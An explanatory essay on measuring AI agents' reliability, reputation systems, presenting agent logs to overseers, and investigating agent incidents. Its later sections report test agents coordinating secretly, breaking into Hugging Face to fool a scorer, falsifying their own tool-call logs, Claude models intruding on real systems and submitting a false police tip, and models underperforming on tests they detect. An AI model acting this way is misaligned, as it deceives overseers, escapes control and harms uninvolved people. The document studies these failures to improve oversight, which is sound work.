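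Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error includes the uncertainty from the hand-labelled sample. With labels for 100 broken and 400 kept promises, the margin in this example is nearly four percentage points either way. Checking 500 randomly chosen promises by hand, without the software, would give a margin of about 1.2 points. The correction is more useful when failures are common or the checker is very accurate.

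When failures are rare, the firm can use the checker to decide which promises people should review. Reviewers check all 582 flagged promises and find 92 real failures. They then check a random 300 of the 4,418 unflagged promises. If they find no failures in that sample, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the checker missed no more than about 44, which puts the overall failure rate between 1.8 and 2.7 per cent.

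The firm should repeat the hand-checking when the agent's model changes. Lee and colleagues show that old error rates remain usable if the checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition failed for one checker on biology questions. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.53 for one model's answers and 1.18 for another's, where 1 is no better than guessing. Using the checker's error rates from one model's answers for both models could make the better model look worse, with misleadingly high confidence.

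### From past jobs to future ones

Even a perfect estimate of an agent's failure rate applies only to a mix of jobs like the one in the sample. Suppose the agent fails on 1 per cent of short contracts and 10 per cent of long ones. If a tenth of last year's contracts were long, its overall failure rate was 1.9 per cent. If half of next quarter's are long, the rate will be 5.5 per cent, although the agent is no worse. The firm can adjust for this if it recorded the type of each job.

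An estimate based on past records cannot adjust for conditions that never occurred in them. In Kirgis and colleagues' airline test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal reliability scores. But on 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and break the airline's policy. An agent's record with cooperative suppliers is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat a supplier who keeps pushing for a higher price.

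A record is evidence about one pairing of model and harness, so the firm should also calculate a separate rate each time the version of either one changes.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If an agent uses one strategy for everything that looks like a test, a thousand more tests will mostly show the same strategy. Ordinary work is better evidence if the agent can't tell which jobs somebody will check. The firm can ensure this by choosing which jobs to check at random after the agent has finished them.

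#### Rare, severe failures

An agent might pay a supplier 70,000 euros instead of 7,000 once in 10,000 payments. To be reasonably confident that the error rate is no higher than that, the firm would need a record of about 30,000 payments without such an error, which is more than an office agent is likely to make.

Kaur calculates how far a clean record should change someone's mind. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that the agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 payments or once in 2,000. A run of 520 clean payments is 0.77 times as likely if the higher error rate is true as if the lower one is, so her belief in the higher rate should fall only from 50 to about 44 per cent. She would need to see about 4,600 clean payments for the lower rate to become ten times as likely as the higher.

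Trying to cause the failure provides much more evidence per test. In Kaur's illustration, a test makes an unsafe agent fail nine times in ten and a safe one fail once in ten. Passing it once provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary test. A test that both agents usually fail would provide almost none. On a test copy of the payment system, the firm could give the agent invoices with an extra zero and see whether it queries them.

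The firm may also worry about failures nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for calculating an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of failure. The method updates the bound after each test, and testing can stop when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method requires independent inputs from the same population, so it doesn't cover new kinds of work. A payment limit in the harness protects against severe errors better than any of these estimates.

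#### Who chose the jobs

An agent can keep a high share of its promises by making only easy ones, and an operator can give the difficult contracts to people. An operator can also run many agents and show customers only the best one. Suppose ten agents each do 20 jobs, with a 5 per cent chance of failing each job. Each agent has a 36 per cent chance of a clean record, and there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will have one. A customer shown only that agent's log would be misled, even though the log is complete and true.

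To prevent this, the operator should commit in advance to counting every job that any of its agents receives from a certain date onward. It should also report how many jobs the agents refused or passed to people.

Using a selected set of records can be legitimate if the estimate accounts for how they were selected. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to choose a rule for releasing an AI system's answers without human review. Experts evaluate the answers that each candidate rule would release, because the error rate among those may differ from the rate among all answers. If a firm later relaxes its rule, it needs a new sample.

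### Reputation systems for agents

A firm that hires an unfamiliar agent has no records of its own and may use other customers' ratings. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for publishing such ratings on a blockchain. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second stores customers' feedback, and a third is for independent checks of an agent's work. *ERC-8004* warns that people can inflate an agent's reputation with fake identities, known as Sybils.

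In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the identities and feedback recorded on three blockchains up to May 2026. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts received their first funds from the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviews | Median cost of moving a score past 90 |
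|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 98.7% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 100.0% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 99.3% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Common funding is circumstantial evidence, since one company might set up accounts for many real customers. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores, which looks automated. Whoever the reviewers were, the scores were easy to manipulate, because one more rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent past 90 on each blockchain.

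Part of the weakness comes from averaging. The contracts accept almost any number as a rating, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians or trimmed averages, and a cap on each reviewer's influence. They also recommend tying feedback to a real payment or task, and making scores more expensive to influence when more money is at stake. These measures have to be combined, because someone who owns two accounts can pay one from the other and obtain a genuine proof of payment for little more than the transaction fee.

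One published version of ERC-8004 requires the agent to authorise each reviewer, so it could avoid reviews from customers who are likely to complain. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied instead let anyone except the agent's owner or operators rate it.

#### Limiting the loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much money fake reputations can put at risk. Each participant states how much trust, in money, it extends to others, and a payment can go through only along a chain of participants with enough unused trust. Suppose honest participants extend a total of $20 to a group of fraudsters. The fraudsters can create 10,000 identities that vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest customer to any of them still draws on the same $20 of trust. The system reserves trust while a payment is unresolved, releases it after positive or neutral feedback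 and uses it up after a complaint.

In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, possible losses stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. The design requires an initial set of honest participants whom everyone accepts. It doesn't estimate how often an agent fails, so customers still need other evidence to judge whether an agent will do good work.

#### Discarded and sold identities

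An operator whose agent has a bad record can register it again under a new name. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains to one main identity. Penalties would stay with the main identity even if the operator unlinked the identity that incurred them. But the operator could still abandon the main identity. Giving newcomers only small jobs or requiring a deposit is safer, because the operator then gains little from a new identity. In AgentValve, a new provider has to pay a fee to receive its initial trust.

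An ERC-8004 identity is transferable, so a fraudster could buy one with excellent ratings. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer also objected that the identity does not specify which model the agent uses. The agent would therefore keep its ratings even if it switched to a much worse model.

### When to reset or discount a record

| What has changed | What to do with the earlier record |
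|---|---|
| The model, or a part of the harness that affects the work | Start a new count |
| The owner of the agent's public identity | Start a new count |
| The mix of jobs | Recalculate from the rates for each type of job |
| The kind of work, or the pressure on the agent | Use only results from similar conditions |
| The checker | Keep the logs and check them again |

When an agent's model is updated, its past successes should stop counting before its past failures do. If failures were erased at each update, an operator could update the model after every bad month and claim a clean record. If the agent once paid the wrong account, the firm should keep that failure on the record until the new version has repeatedly handled the same case correctly in tests.

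Starting again can also waste useful evidence, since a small update may leave most of the agent's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the old version did 300 jobs without a failure and the new one has done 50. The new record alone gives an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate. If the firm counts each old job as half a new one, it has the equivalent of 200 clean jobs and a bound of 1.5 per cent. But the weight of one half is a guess, so the firm should give Alice both figures and let her use the higher one for any job where a mistake would be expensive.

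## Presenting the records to the people who rely on them

Alice will read the agent's closing message but probably not the log, so the firm has to decide which parts of the log to show her.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent's action log while it worked. Afterwards, many took shortcuts, such as checking the plan and assuming the agent had followed it, accepting code that passed its tests, or skimming the agent's summary of its changes. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to take the agent's word. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, because every line "looked legit".

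Trusting the plan is the riskiest of these shortcuts. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. But the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and one read and approved every line of code that colleagues' systems would depend on.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a short script for copying data between Excel files. Three read the agent's plan attentively. While the agent worked, two looked away from the screen, and one made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did. A study of four people doing one task can't show how common this is. Alice also doesn't need to know how a script works if its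 output is right, and one engineer caught a fault by looking at the output.

### A better display raised confidence more than accuracy

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make the record easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that works in a web browser.

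In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished work. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers as wrong when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent when given a short text with clickable citations, and 65 per cent when given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between summaries. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart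 draws attention to the process.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if nobody could tell. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The last column gives Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

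| | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 and 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct verdicts came from rejecting fewer right answers. So participants caught no more errors with the new display, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

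The study had 12 participants, so these results are imprecise and can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Participants could also use a browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference. The green ticks probably contributed to the extra confidence. The researchers placed them according to the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. On Alice's page, a tick should appear only if software or a person has compared the claim with the log.

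### What Alice should see first

A page for the contract review might show these items, in this order:

| Item | Example | Support for showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | "The totals add up": no calculation since the last edit | Participants' requests and researchers' advice; order untested |
| Open promises | Payment schedule, owed to Alice, due Thursday at 16:00 | Reasoning only |
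| Gaps | Nine contracts not opened, with their names; no log entries from 14:05 to 14:20 | Participants valued seeing what the agent had not found; no separate test |
| Supported claims, with links | "Contract 17 needs 90 days' notice": opens the clause | Part of the display that speeded up error-finding |
| A sample to check | Three contracts drawn at random | Sound statistics; no test of whether reviewers do the checks |

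The page should list unsupported claims first because Alice may stop reading early. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend marking claims about results when the log contains no action that verified them. They also suggest showing which planned steps the agent never carried out. A participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted unverified requirements highlighted. Alice may then assume that everything further down is correct, so the page should state what the software compared, using wording such as "found in the mail server's records" rather than "verified".

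Links have the best support, but they can mislead. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display offered evidence for it, and they didn't notice that the evidence was insufficient. Links also lead only to what the agent looked at. One participant could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Alice would have the same trouble with 31 well-documented contract summaries unless the page also named the nine contracts the agent had not opened.

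A gap in the log should take up space on the page. If the harness recorded nothing for 15 minutes, the page should show an empty block with the start and end times. Otherwise the entries on either side will look consecutive.

Software should choose the sample, because people tend to check whatever is easy. Many participants checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error somewhere else. Random selection avoids this, and the firm can add any item where a mistake would be expensive. Software may also learn to pick out risky decisions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) provides a benchmark for this in software work, and the benchmark includes requirements that an agent left out.

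Catalan and colleagues, like Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, point to "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer. For example, the page could ask Alice to enter the notice period for a sampled contract before it reveals the agent's figure. That would take her longer, so the firm should reserve it for important terms. Catalan and colleagues also suggest having agents speak, to hold people's attention, but this could make people trust the agent too readily. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment with 2,165 Americans, found that people rated a system's information as more accurate when they heard it as well as read it.

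### How human-like wording affects reliance

The same experiment compared "I" with "the system". Participants rated the information as more accurate and less risky with "I", but only in one context. People don't always act on their ratings.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, also measured behaviour. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name and an informal tone, expressed warmth and empathy, and asked friendly questions. The least human-like was neutral and factual, with a robot symbol. People rated the first version 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and wrote more to it (*d* = 0.25, read like Hedges' *g*). But in a game with real rewards, they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both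 versions (*d* = 0.002). Some effects differed between countries. Human-like design raised stated trust in Brazil, and one version lowered it in Japan.

Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, got a different result when they tested whether people would follow advice. They asked 462 working adults which of two countries had the larger population. The AI always recommended the country the person had not chosen, so its advice was wrong whenever the person was right. Half the participants got a neutral message, and the rest got a warmer one that acknowledged their perspective and called their first choice understandable.

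The warmer message multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 1.51 and of following right advice by 1.80. If 40 per cent of people would follow either kind of advice from the neutral message, about 50 per cent would follow wrong advice and 55 per cent right advice from the warmer one. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The warmer message was also longer and more flattering, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered.

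Alice's situation is more like this experiment than a chat about food, because she has to decide whether to accept a statement of fact. However, the effect may be weaker in office work. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that warmth and apparent understanding predicted trust across more than 2,000 conversations, and that such effects were stronger for personal topics like relationship advice.

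Believing that a system is intelligent may do more to make people take its advice than believing it has feelings. Mizrak and colleagues describe an experiment with 410 people in which those who considered a model intelligent were much more likely to take its advice, but those who credited it with experiences were not.

#### Apologies

An apology can improve people's opinion of an agent that has made a mistake. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study of 37 people, agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* found that robots' apologies worked better on people who believed the robot had conscious experience.

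None of this makes the next job more reliable. *From Apology to Action* (2026) points out that a model may say it is apologising to repair trust and then defect in the next round of a game. Human-like language can also make a failure worse for the operator. According to the review *Humanizing Machines* (2025), it raises expectations, so a single failure can make users angrier.

Explanations do at least as well as apologies. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users generally preferred apologies that explained the error, although preferences varied with the mistake and the person. An experiment with 261 people, summarised by TU Dortmund, compared two ways of responding to a system failure: human-like responses and explanations. Both restored stated trust about equally, but more people continued to use the system after an explanation. Continued use benefits the operator, but it benefits Alice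 only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

### Four phrases rewritten

The firm can replace phrases that suggest a mind with the facts that the records hold.

| The agent's phrase | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "I remember your rule about payments." | "Stored note, 12 January, written by the agent from Alice's message: payments above 5,000 euros need her approval." |
| "Don't worry, I'll make sure you get the schedule." | "Payment schedule: owed to Alice, due Thursday 15 January, 16:00. Not yet sent." |
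| "I've carefully reviewed all 40 contracts." | "Opened 31 of 40 contracts. Not opened: the nine listed below. Nobody has checked the summaries." |
| "I'm so sorry, I misread contract 17. I'll be more careful." | "Correction: contract 17 needs 90 days' notice, not 30. Schedule updated. Other notice periods not rechecked." |

The first rewrite shows Alice who wrote the note and when, so she can see whether it predates a change she has made. The last one leaves out the promise to be more careful, which nobody could check, and includes a warning that the same mistake may affect other contracts. Software should fill in the dates, counts and names from the records. If the model writes the new phrases, they will be no more reliable than the old ones but may be more convincing because they look like data.

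### The case for conversational language

Avoiding "I" can make sentences clumsy. In The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, ChatGPT defends the first person by comparing "I misunderstood your question" with "The model was unable to understand the question". The essay's author replies that the system could ask the user to rephrase. That and most of the other rewritten phrases work for short messages, but they work less well when several agents and people have shared a job and Alice needs to know who did what.

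People also attribute minds to machines whatever the wording. In another study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot that had instructions not to pose as human. Everyone knew it was a chatbot, yet 75 per cent rated it as at least somewhat conscious. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not. Participants wrote about the flow of the conversation, how well the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied, none of which would change if a pronoun were removed. Most also wanted future systems to be more human-like.

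These are good reasons not to ban "I". "I opened 31 of the 40 contracts" is clear, and far more useful to Alice than "The system has completed its review". The words to remove are those the records can't support, such as "carefully" or "make sure".

### Whether plain wording improves decisions

Mizrak and colleagues' results suggest that neutral wording makes people less likely to follow advice, without making them clearly better at telling good advice from bad. Whether that helps depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with them. Suppose it disagrees with people on 100 questions and is right about 80 of them. If 40 per cent of people follow neutral advice, they correct 32 wrong answers and abandon 8 right ones. With the warmer wording, they correct about 44 and abandon 10, so the neutral wording leaves them worse off. The neutral wording would leave them better off if the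 agent were right about only 20.

Information about the quality of a particular answer is more promising. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which people gave a chatbot's advice less weight when its explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. The rewritten phrases add this kind of information and also remove the human-like wording. If they helped Alice, the list of missing contracts in the third phrase would probably have helped her more than the removal of "I".

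The firm could find out by giving reviewers reports on finished jobs, some with known errors, in four versions: conversational or plain, each with and without the evidence. It should count how many correct and faulty reports the reviewers accept, and measure how long they take. If a version makes reviewers reject more of both, it has only lowered their trust. A better version would lead them to reject more of the faulty reports while still accepting the correct ones.

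## Investigating an incident from the records

If a bank statement shows that the firm paid invoice 2291 twice, Alice knows that something went wrong and needs the records to find out how. The firm could work this out in an afternoon by following the steps that investigators took, on a far larger scale, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning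 and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Preserve the records

The firm may delete old logs every month, and restarting the agent can wipe its working files. So before anyone repairs anything, somebody should copy the logs, the memory store and the saved model inputs, and give a witness a cryptographic hash of the copy. The firm should also ask the bank and the model's provider to keep their records.

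Most of the OpenAI transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the containers, the closed-off environments in which the agents ran, had reset during the work. An unknown share also ended early. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, so the agents had plenty of time to tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues found agents that had tried to edit or delete messages but none that had succeeded. They think the agents probably did not alter the board in any way that matters, but they cannot rule it out.

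The logs of the break-in, which involved roughly 17,600 actions, were also incomplete, according to the developer Brian Kuan. A victim's records are usually less complete because its servers log the requests they receive, but not the attacker's instructions and reasoning, which are on someone else's computer.

### Fix the questions

An investigator who starts reading a log without a question in mind will tend to answer whichever questions the log makes easy. For the double payment, Alice might ask several questions, each tied to a particular record: whether the bank moved the money twice, whether the agent requested both payments, whether she approved both, and what was in the agent's input the second time.

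On 29 July, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, what their reasoning was, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test itself contributed. The other six resemble questions that METR had already published for such investigations, which makes it less likely that OpenAI steered them.

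The agreement also excluded several questions: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It has said elsewhere that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that their intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The report therefore covers one week in detail but tells readers very little about whether OpenAI could have prevented what happened. Wijk and colleagues published the list of exclusions, so readers should not take the lack of findings on those points as evidence that there were no problems.

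### Build a timeline

The next step is to put events from all the records in order, using one time zone, and to mark which times come from a record and which the investigator has inferred. A short timeline of the Hugging Face incident looks like this:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent posts the first message on the main message board |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet |
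| 11 July, early morning | An agent finds a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others turn to the attack |
| 11 July, afternoon | An agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, including those of the attack's main coordinators |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the message board |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 29 July | The outside investigators begin work |

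The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for any single action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators worked out approximate times on their second visit. The report dates the start of the test runs to 7 July in one place and 8 July in another, which may be the difference between Californian time and the UTC used in the transcripts. A firm can avoid both problems by having the harness put a UTC time on every entry.

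Wijk and colleagues looked for causes by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, because the order of events does not establish what caused them. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinator. The coordinator's name began with "PHASEONE", which the investigators took for a phase of some joint project until their third visit, although they had read a great many messages by then. A misreading like this can persist through further reading if each new message seems to fit it, so it helps to write down early what each unfamiliar term probably means and to test the guess.

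### Compare records from different sources

If the bank shows two payments and the harness log shows one request, the payment tool probably retried it. If the log also shows two requests, the agent asked for the payment twice.

Wijk and colleagues had two main sources: a message board with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 agent transcripts. To find gaps in the transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts held only a bit over 90 per cent of it because pieces were missing. With a sample of only 100, an estimate near 90 per cent has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. But the check takes little work, and any firm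 with two logs can copy it.

How the records were selected matters as much as how many there are. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. They couldn't tell from this set how many agents had read the messages and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. From these, the investigators established that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

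But both sources came from OpenAI. Matching the transcripts against the requests that reached Hugging Face's servers would be a much stronger check, because neither company wrote the other's records.

### Why the log has to be out of the agent's reach

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that agents had falsified the records of their own tool calls. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot. Judging by their reasoning, the agents hoped to deceive the test's scorer rather than people. The count is a minimum because more skilful falsifications are less likely to be noticed.

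A log that the agent can falsify is only another self-report, and fingerprints and witnesses do not help if an entry was false from the start. The firm therefore needs at least one record that the agent cannot write or alter. For the double payment, the bank's record meets this need.

### Check automated findings by hand

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. Nobody could have read them all in six days, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check.

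Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents made errors that nobody noticed for some time. The agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the attackers' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their teamwork more impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had.

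Anthropic ran into a related problem when it tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on past incidents. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and they accepted this.

An investigator should therefore treat an automated finding as a lead. For every finding that the conclusions depend on, a person should read the original passage with enough context to understand it. For the rest, a person can check a random sample that includes records in which the software found nothing. The investigator should also use a different model from the one under investigation, and tell it to report the agent's actions first and then what the agent wrote about them.

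### State what the records cannot settle

Wijk and colleagues say they do not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They could not test possible causes by rerunning the agents under altered conditions, because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not access. OpenAI said that its own researchers no longer had access either.

Claims about what an agent believed need the most care. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. It explained that the models had mistaken these systems for part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had said it believed.

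The explanation for the attack changed partly because of a series of reruns, in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude had written that it was in a simulation, but the claim that it attacked because it believed this was a theory, and apparently a poor one for this model.

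### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic had most of the evidence for its incidents long before it knew about them. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, it began searching its stored transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. In one, Claude had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it had published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

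The search took about a day, and the transcripts had existed for up to three months. Anthropic acknowledged that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

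Sampling works well for estimating how often common events happen, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. If reviewers had drawn 1 per cent of the runs at random, they would have had about a 94 per cent chance (0.99⁶) of drawing none of the six. To find rare and serious events, reviewers should first do a crude search of all the runs, then look more closely at whatever it turns up.

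A search can find incidents only in the records it covers. The July search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Checking that a search finds the known cases is a sensible test, but there were only four, all of one kind.

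The records already contained a different kind of incident. On 18 July, five days before the first search began, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder and falsely suggested that the sender might have seen someone relevant. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

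Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to police dates reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Both sides had held a record of the tip for over two months, but nobody had read it. Anthropic had been searching for break-ins, and a web form with invented facts is easy to overlook.

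Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action Anthropic found, and judges that the cases had minimal effect on the world. The tip probably did have minimal effect, but because of the spam filter.

A firm that pays for logging can easily assume that someone is also reading the log. Somebody has to be responsible for reading it, with a list of events to look for and a deadline. For the office agent, the list might include any payment without a matching approval and any message to an address the firm has never used. Ordinary software can check for both every night.

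Some checks can run before the action. Anthropic now has software that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The person still has to take the alert seriously. A separate system reviews Anthropic's training tasks, and staff dismissed some of its correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use.

### Who may see the records

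The outsiders at OpenAI worked on the company's terms. They had six days on its premises, over three visits, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could ask for data but not fetch it themselves. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, although it had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they had to paraphrase some of the others.

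The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers, who cannot judge redactions they cannot see, can decide whether to believe three named people who saw the full text.

Investigators need a company's invitation to get this kind of access. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware their report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate in future, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, which is also the best argument for making independent investigation compulsory, since investigators with a legal right of access would not have to worry about whether companies would invite outsiders again.

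The people harmed also have a claim to know what happened. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, nor did the Philadelphia police agree to take part in Anthropic's. Under a voluntary system, they learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Outside scrutiny also improves the company's own work. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident because it was preparing records for METR, and OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out the limits of the smaller one in their draft.

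There are serious arguments against compulsion. Staff may talk less freely to someone whose findings could end up in court, and Wijk and colleagues relied on researchers who were willing to explain how the data came about. Compulsion may also be slow. The voluntary investigation started eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a public authority might struggle to start as quickly. Transcripts can contain trade secrets, personal data and details of unfixed security holes. Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed in its October report partly to avoid exposing such holes. A company that expects an authority to demand its logs also has a motive to keep fewer of them.

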